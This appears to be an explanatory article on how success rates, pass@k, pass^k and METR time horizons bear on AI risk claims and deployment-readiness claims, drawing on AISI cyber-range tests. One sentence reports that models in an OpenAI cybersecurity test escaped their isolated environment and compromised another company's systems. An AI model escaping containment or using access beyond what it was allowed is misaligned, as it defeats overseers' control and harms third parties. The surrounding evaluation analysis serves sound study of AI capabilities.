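# How Often Must an AI System Succeed? Success Thresholds for Risk Claims and for Deployment-Readiness Claims

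## What are the two kinds of claim, and what is a success rate?

AI developers test their models before release, mostly by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete. Some tests measure skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, while others measure skills that an employer would pay for. Often these are the same skill, since a company that wants a secure network may pay someone to try to break into it.

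Suppose a tester has a model try to break into the same practice network ten times, and it succeeds three times. Three successes are enough for someone worried about crime to conclude that the model can break into the network. The head of a security firm, who had hoped to leave the model working overnight unsupervised, looks at the same results and concludes from the seven failures that she can't rely on it for this task.

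The worried person has made a *risk claim*, which is a statement that a system has, or may have, a capability that could cause serious harm. "This model can break into a small company's network" is a risk claim. So is the weaker "we cannot exclude that it could". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several developers acted on claims of the weaker kind, adding safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

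A *ruling-out claim* is a statement that a system lacks such a capability or falls short of a stated danger threshold. An example is "This model cannot break into a small company's network." *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for help with biological weapons.

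A *readiness claim* is a statement that people can trust a system to do a job without checking each result. An example is the claim that the head of the security firm has just rejected, "This model can test our network every night without an engineer going over its work."

### Why the same task can end in success once and failure the next time

An *attempt* is one complete try by an AI system at one task. Testers also call it a run, a trial or a rollout.

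Attempts at the same task differ because a language model produces text partly by chance. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token, but answers still vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens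 the software picks.

A changed word may not affect a short answer, but it can matter a great deal when the model works as an *agent*, taking many steps with tools such as a command line and reacting to the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In the invented example, the model may try the right password file on one attempt, and on another it may spend all its time on a route that cannot work.

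*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to test whether an agent can handle the same request again and again. The benchmark imitates customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model plays a customer who wants to return an item or change a flight, and the agent under test has to help while following the company's rules. The customer's instructions and the company's database stay the same on every repeat, but the words on both sides of the conversation are drawn at random, which provides enough variety for the test.

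### What counts as a success

Testers usually score each attempt as either a success or a failure. For computer code, the standard method is the unit test, a small program that runs the code on known inputs and checks the output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this method to score Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 short programming problems, with an average of nearly eight unit tests per problem. For agents, testers check the state of the world after the attempt. An agent may say it has booked a flight, so Anthropic advises checking whether the reservation exists in the database. Yao and colleagues check that the database at the end of the conversation matches the only correct final version and that the customer received the necessary information. They score the attempt one if it passes both checks and zero otherwise.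 Testers also set a limit on each attempt, and some failures might have been successes under a more generous limit.

These methods are quick and objective, but they can pass runs that should fail and fail runs that should pass. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass even if it returned an order without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on a later version of the same benchmark by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Tasks can also be faulty. When a leading model fails a task on all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic's engineers suspect the task first. If a developer offers a score of zero in support of a ruling-out claim, the score may therefore reflect a faulty task rather than the model's inability.

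Automatic scoring can overstate an agent's success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Three successes in ten therefore means that three attempts passed one particular check, and a customer might have accepted fewer.

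### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The *success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, so the model in the example has a rate of 30% on its task. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its long-run rate precisely, because a model with a long-run rate of 15% or 50% could quite easily succeed three times in ten.

Two other measures describe what happens over several attempts. *Pass@k*, read "pass at k", is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, where the tester chooses k. *Pass^k*, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed. When k is 1, both equal the success rate. If a model sometimes succeeds at a task and sometimes fails, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0 as k grows.

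Chen and colleagues used pass@k because programmers also write several versions and keep the one that works. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one try at each and 70.2% with a hundred. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where each customer gets one conversation and expects it to go well.

Pass@k assumes that a person or a piece of software can recognise the good attempt among the bad ones. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with an improved version of Codex. The model solved 77.5% of the problems when they used unit tests to select from a hundred tries. It solved 44.5% when they didn't run the tests and instead chose the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability.

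Published success rates are usually averages over many tasks, which can differ from the rate on any one task. If a tester sets ten tasks, allows ten attempts at each, and counts thirty successes, the model may have succeeded three times on every task, or every time on three tasks and never on the other seven. The average is 30% in both cases, but in the second the model's owner could hand over those three jobs with some confidence, and further attempts at the other seven would probably be wasted. Real results tend to lie between these extremes. Codex's average was 28.8%, but Chen and colleagues print three problems on which its chances of passing in a single try were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

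In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a central criticism of how researchers test agents: an average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. They propose running each task several times and computing a separate success rate for each. They then score consistency, giving a task a 1 if all its attempts end the same way and a 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so an employer needs much more than consistency in this sense. Rabanser and colleagues also object that a success rate counts all failures equally, whether the agent makes a formatting error or deletes a file.

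### What surrounds the number

A success rate describes a model together with the setup in which it was tested. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or larger budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers may prompt the model to break the task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or have several copies of it criticise each other's work. The institute warns that without such effort, testers may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the model. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The institute also lists generating several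 answers and choosing the best, so deciding how many attempts to allow is part of elicitation.

A success rate also does not show by itself how much danger there is. To judge that, testers need a *threat model*, a stated account of who would cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno explains that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it removes a real obstacle for a particular actor, and that the remaining steps matter as much as the skill. Musheno gives an example from biology. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants,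 using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a sequence of laboratory steps. A high success rate at writing protocols therefore supports a much narrower risk claim than it might seem to.

The actor in a threat model can also be the AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

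Two kinds of document connect these tests to decisions. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which safeguards are required when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions. Most ruling-out claims appear in system cards, but developers follow no common standard for how much detail to give about the tests behind those claims.

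### The thesis, and the suspicion about it

The usual defence of both people in the opening example is that their claims require different success rates. Occasional success is enough for a risk claim, but a readiness claim requires *dependable success*, meaning success on nearly every attempt, with the exact rate depending on how serious a failure would be. On this view, a model that succeeds three times in ten can be both dangerous and unfit to work alone.

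*When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, covers the risk half of the thesis. Attackers can often try many times and need to succeed only once, so a success rate of 1% may suggest far less danger than there is. The readiness half is close to common sense among engineers. Anthropic's guide recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. It also describes how the same set of tasks can be used first to ask "Can we do this at all?" and later, as the product matures, "Can we still do this reliably?"

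If the thesis is right that occasional success is enough to establish a danger, then a developer who wants to rule out the danger has to show that the model does not succeed even occasionally, not just that it often fails.

Having two standards invites suspicion because people can pick the convenient one. A developer eager to release a model could call it safe because it does not succeed consistently, then advertise it as ready for work based on its best attempts. People could also be tempted to overstate a risk, since an alarming capability makes good publicity even if it appears once in a hundred tries.

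Some of the evidence for this suspicion comes from Stein-Perlman. Google DeepMind said its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields because the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". One would expect the word "consistently" in a readiness claim. On a test of AI research skills, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. DeepMind made that correction itself, and it made the model look more capable, so the episode is better evidence that the choice of standard matters than that anyone chose in bad faith. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the companies mostly do not explain what result would have changed their minds. Without that explanation, an outsider cannot tell which standard a company applied,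 or whether it chose the standard before seeing the scores.

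## How can one success rate support both claims?

A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but will almost never succeed in all ten. Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same success rate without either making a mistake. But the calculation needs an accurate success rate for a single task, which published figures often do not provide.

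### From one attempt to ten

Call the model's success rate on a task p, and suppose that its attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of any other. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

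pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that all k attempts succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

If p is 0.3 and k is 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so pass@10 is about 97%. Pass^10 is 0.3^10, or about one chance in 170,000.

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
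| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

Some engineers distrust pass@k because it rises so quickly with k. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a twenty-sided die, which lands on any chosen number only 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Almost any system looks good if the tester makes k large enough, and Brooker argues that people who use agents do not forgive nine failures because the tenth attempt worked. He accepts the measure for simple tasks where software can reliably recognise a success and no one has to sit through the failures.

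A tester could also make a good system look bad by reporting pass^k with a large k. A system that succeeds 99% of the time, for example, has a pass^100 of only 37%. The situation should therefore determine k. For a risk claim, k is the number of tries an attacker could make, and for a readiness claim, it is the number of jobs that have to go right.

Independence between attempts is also an assumption. Testers can come close to it by starting every attempt from the same clean state. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may learn from a failed attempt and be more likely to succeed on the next, or the failure may alert the victim and make success less likely.

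### Estimating from a handful of attempts

Testers do not know p, only that c of their n attempts succeeded. With few attempts, putting c/n into the two formulas in place of p gives, on average, a pass@k that is too low and a pass^k that is too high.

A better method is to count groups of attempts. Suppose three of ten attempts succeeded and k is 2. Ten attempts form 45 pairs. Both attempts failed in 21 pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. Both succeeded in three pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%. Putting the success rate of 0.3 into the formulas would give 51% and 9%.

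Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write out the general version. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. For a single task:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For a benchmark with many tasks, testers compute these values for each task and then take the average.

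The method is uninformative when k equals n, because there is only one group to count. With ten attempts, any number of successes from one to nine gives an estimated pass@10 of 100% and pass^10 of 0%. To estimate either measure well at k = 10, a tester needs many more than ten attempts. Otherwise the tester must use the first pair of formulas, whose results are only as accurate as the estimate of p.

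### A real three in ten

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result with these numbers. It had tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The test used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack.

AISI calls the range "The Last Ones". It simulates a company network of about 20 machines across four subnets, according to a later AISI post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network and direct it to attack, so it does not have to break in from outside.

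Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. According to AISI, an attempt of that length costs about $85 with Anthropic's earlier models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. No model had finished the range before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each, more than half of the attack.

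The test may understate what the model can do, because the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have improved its results. But the test may also overstate how well the model would do on a real network, because the range had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms.

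AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. That conclusion is a fairly narrow risk claim. One completed attempt would have supported it almost as well as three, because it is about whether the model can carry out such an attack, not how often it succeeds.

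In *Mythos or mirage*, Rhidian Jowers (2026) of the security company Airbus Protect read the 30% success rate both ways, calling a 70% failure rate "catastrophic" for defence and the three successes a "terrifyingly cheap" way into a network for an attacker. The claim about attackers is fair, since all ten attempts would have cost about $850 at the price of the older Opus models. The claim about defence goes further than the evidence, because AISI tested the model only as an attacker. Its failures are evidence about whether a company could rely on it to probe a network for weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about how well it would guard one. Jowers also suggests that experts gave the model some guidance during the test, whereas AISI describes the attacks as autonomous.

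The trade publication Help Net Security drew a more reassuring message in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, reporting that AISI found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI did not find this, because it had not tested the model on a hardened network. The article conflates unreliable success on an easy network with the lack of any result on a hard one. It also shows how easily the word "reliably" can make a risk finding sound reassuring.

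### Later results on the range

Later models and versions soon changed the figures. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, where the earlier one had failed. The two versions confused the public discussion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were looking at results for the weaker, early version, while Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one.

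The most recent results on "The Last Ones" are from July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI charted the average number of steps completed, which is useful for comparing models that rarely finish but doesn't show how often a model completed the attack.

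AISI has since built harder ranges. In December it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the hardest, "Zero Energy", in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's count at twelve out of twelve. At that rate the two readings no longer conflict, because the model can plainly carry out the attack and also looks dependable on this network.

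### How little ten attempts establish

For three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for the long-run success rate, is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, there would be only about a 1-in-40 chance of three or more successes in ten attempts, and if it were 65%, there would be about the same chance of three or fewer.

This uncertainty affects the two readings differently. At a rate of 7%, someone with ten independent attempts at this network would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, while at 65% they would be almost certain to. An estimate of the danger could therefore be badly off in either direction. Pass^10, however, is only about 1.4% even at the top of the interval, so the head of the security firm can be confident that the model would not get through ten nights without a failure. The narrow risk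 claim is just as safe, because the model did complete the attack, whatever its true success rate.

Small samples make comparisons between models even less reliable. The difference between two successes in ten and three in ten is too small to support any conclusion about which model is better. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, they would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is further evidence that it had improved.

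More attempts would make the estimate more precise, but the number needed grows quickly. A tester needs about 320 attempts to estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points. At $85 each, those attempts would cost around $27,000 for one model on one network.

A perfect record has the same weakness. After twelve successes in twelve attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate extends down to about 74%. A model with that rate would succeed ten times in a row only about 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be much better than that, but twelve attempts are too few to establish it.

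### Why an average hides the answer

"The Last Ones" is a single task, so the formulas apply to it directly once someone has estimated p. Putting an average success rate over many tasks into the same formulas can give very wrong answers.

For example, METR estimated that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This length is the model's 50% *time horizon*. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

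Suppose each task in the varying third is a coin flip. The average success rate over all the tasks is then 50%, as before. With ten attempts at each task, the model solves the easy third every time, almost every task in the varying third at least once, and none of the hard third. Pass@10 is therefore about 67%. The model succeeds on all ten attempts almost only in the easy third, so pass^10 is about 33%. If every task were a coin flip, pass@10 would be 99.9% and pass^10 would be 0.1%.

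The coin-flip assumption matters little here. If success rates in the varying third were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the results would be 64% and 36%. A more serious problem is that METR makes only six attempts at each task, too few to establish that GPT-5 always or never solves it. A system with a long-run success rate of 90% on a task will succeed in all six attempts slightly more than half the time, but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all of ten attempts. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved may have long-run success rates below 100%, which would pull pass^10 below 33%. GPT-5 may also be able to solve some of the "never" tasks occasionally, which would push pass@10 above 67%.

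Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same effect directly. They ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks that involve fixing a reported problem in a real software project. One model, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded on average 34.4% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for it, five attempts would have produced at least one success on about 88% of tasks and five successes on about 0.5%. The measured rates were 52.9% for at least one success (pass@5) and 15.5% for five successes (pass^5). The table compares these results with those of a stronger model, Devstral-2, and with the calculation for GPT-5.

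| Model | Average success rate | k | pass@k if all tasks were equally hard | pass@k with uneven tasks | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | pass^k with uneven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (calculated from METR's split) | 50% | 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 0.1% | 33% |
| DeepSWE-preview (measured) | 34.4% | 5 | 88% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 (measured) | 63.5% | 5 | 99% | 76.2% | 10% | 49.1% |

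In every row, uneven difficulty lowers pass@k and raises pass^k, as it does for any k above 1. Retrying helps little on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so it helps less on a benchmark with more of these tasks. Uneven difficulty also concentrates failures on the hard tasks, so the model succeeds on every attempt at more of the other tasks. If the model either always or never solves each task, both measures equal the average success rate for every k.

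A person who assumes that all tasks are equally difficult will therefore overestimate the model's chance of eventually succeeding and underestimate its reliability on its best tasks. DeepSWE-preview failed all five attempts on nearly half of its tasks, so retrying up to five times would not have helped a user with those. An employer who could identify the dependable 15.5% of tasks in advance could rely on the model for them much more than its average success rate suggests.

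The spread matters when someone repeats the same task, but not when each attempt is at a different task picked at random. Suppose a model can always break into 30% of company networks and never into the other 70%. A criminal who wants to break into one particular company gains nothing by trying ten times. A criminal who will take any victim and tries ten random companies has the full 97% chance of getting into at least one. Likewise, an employer who hands over ten random jobs from such a mixture has only a 0.0006% chance that all ten succeed, even though the model is perfectly consistent on each job. Which calculation applies depends on the threat model or the job description.

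Published results often leave out what a reader would need to assess both claims. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a different set of longer scenarios. The first figure depends heavily on how many attempts the model had at each challenge, and the average does not show how much the success rate varied between scenarios.

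AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview contains both good and bad examples of such reporting. It reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts on a named range, which is enough to calculate the chances of success and their uncertainty. It also reports an average success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. That average is consistent with the model solving anywhere from 21% to 73% of the tasks five times out of five, and anywhere from 73% to 99.9% at least once. Reporting the number of successes on each task would replace both ranges with estimates.

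## How much does a measured capability shrink when the required success rate rises?

In METR's measurements, requiring a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% shortens the tasks it can handle by a factor of roughly four to ten. Nobody has measured how much shorter they become at 99%. The two best-known ways to calculate this gave similar answers for models in early 2025, but their answers differ by a factor of about thirty for a leading model a year later.

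### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with the rules given only through examples, takes about an hour. The longest take up to 30 hours.

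To find these lengths, METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) When METR had no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimated one. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the curve is:

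success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means one failure for every four successes, so (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a smaller fraction if β is less than 1.

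### The gap between 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) recorded METR's figures for GPT-5 at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Alexander Barry's March 2026 research note for METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its results imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

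| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on hour-long tasks. It took another year for a model to succeed on them 80% of the time.

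The figures for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate literally. The task suite had too few long tasks to separate the best models, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

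METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes much longer tasks, and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

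A claim that a model "can finish" tasks of a given length is incomplete without a success rate. METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the one-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is also a 50% horizon, and 50% horizons are still four to ten times as long as 80% horizons, then its 80% horizon would be only about four to ten hours.

### Why the curve exaggerates the gap

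As models improve, the gap in the table appears to widen, in large part because of the shape of the logistic curve. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail at trivial ones. Fitting those few failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

Barry showed the effect by editing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the edits only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Across recent models, he found that reasonable alternative curves lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

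The version that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it had the same steepness for every model. For Opus 4.6, it implies horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about five instead of ten. Correcting METR's usual curve for errors in the human times also lowers the ratio, to about six, though Barry considers that correction very uncertain. Five is probably a better guide than ten.

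Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, object to another part of METR's method, the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve shared by all models and found that difficulty barely changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Their curve predicted held-out results better than one with constant steepness.

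This matters for the 80% figures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, which both fall within that range. If a model's success rate is nearly the same on 5-minute and 25-minute tasks, a small error in the rate can move the estimated horizon from one to the other.

The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that a single person's time is within about a factor of three of a task's true length in 80% of cases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so METR's trend is more trustworthy than any individual horizon.

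### Ord's half-life model

Ord proposed a simpler account of why success falls with length. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, the *hazard*. If it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the model's half-life:

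success rate = 0.5^(t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A model that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

If T50 is the task length at which the system succeeds 50% of the time, the horizon at any other success rate p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The horizon is 0.32 of T50 at 80%, about 1/7 at 90%, about 1/69 at 99% and about 1/700 at 99.9%. Each additional nine in the required success rate therefore divides the horizon by about ten.

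Ord based his model on the idea that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. When he compared his curve with METR's in 2025, it fitted some AI systems better and others worse. He judged the two about equally good overall and preferred his because it has one adjustable number instead of two.

The curves are hard to tell apart in the middle, where most of the information is, but diverge at the ends. The next table shows what each curve implies. The last row uses the version with the same steepness for every model.

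| Model | 80%: half-life model | 80%: logistic | 99%: half-life model | 99%: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 min | 15 min | 51 s | 38 s |
| GPT-5 | 44 min | 25 min | 2 min | 29 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 h 50 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 min | 19 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (same steepness) | 2 h 40 min | 1 h 35 min | 7 min | 2 min |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the choice of curve makes little difference given the noise in the data. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model seems to overestimate the 80% horizon, even compared with the more favourable logistic fit. METR's usual curve gives implausible results at 99%, with the 99% horizon halving between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 while the 50% horizon grows twelvefold. This is more likely because a few failures on easy tasks distorted the curve than because the newer model is less dependable on short tasks.

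### Do models become less likely to fail as a task goes on?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Fergus Hamilton fitted curves that allow the hazard to rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for leading models and fell faster for people. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and accepted that AI agents probably do not have a constant half-life, and that their hazard declines.

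Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot establish that the hazard (the chance of failure per unit of time) falls as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose a model has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. With a single half-life, 47% at one hour would mean about 0.06% at ten hours. The hazard is constant on each task, but it appears to fall steeply because the ten-hour successes come from the easier tasks.

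Repeated attempts can help separate the explanations. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in both of two attempts at a 30-minute task should be as common as succeeding in one attempt at a 60-minute task, because both require 60 minutes without failure. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others. If the hazard falls during an attempt, the single long attempt should succeed more often.

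Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in the older data, the evidence suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that attempts are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones. Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because difficulty for an AI might grow faster than human time does.

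Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task avoid part of this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success fell geometrically with length, as Ord's original model implies. The rate of decline depended heavily on the task, and success fell fastest where an early wrong edit invalidated every later step.

The dispute matters for deciding whether to leave an agent running, but not for estimating the average success rate on tasks of a given length. If the hazard really falls as a task proceeds, an agent that has done the first hour correctly deserves more trust in the second. If the apparent fall comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, the first hour is mainly evidence of whether this task is easy or hard.

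### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate because that level is the easiest to estimate robustly. One or two wrongly scored tasks have little effect on the estimate at 50%, but at 99%, where a model should fail once in a hundred tries, they could outnumber the real failures.

Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks limited every model to 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. So many tasks are needed because a model with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so even a perfect record only just rules out a lower rate. The suite Kwa was writing about had only about 170 tasks in total, ranging from one second to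 30 hours, and the larger one METR released later that month had 228. The tasks for a 99% horizon would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

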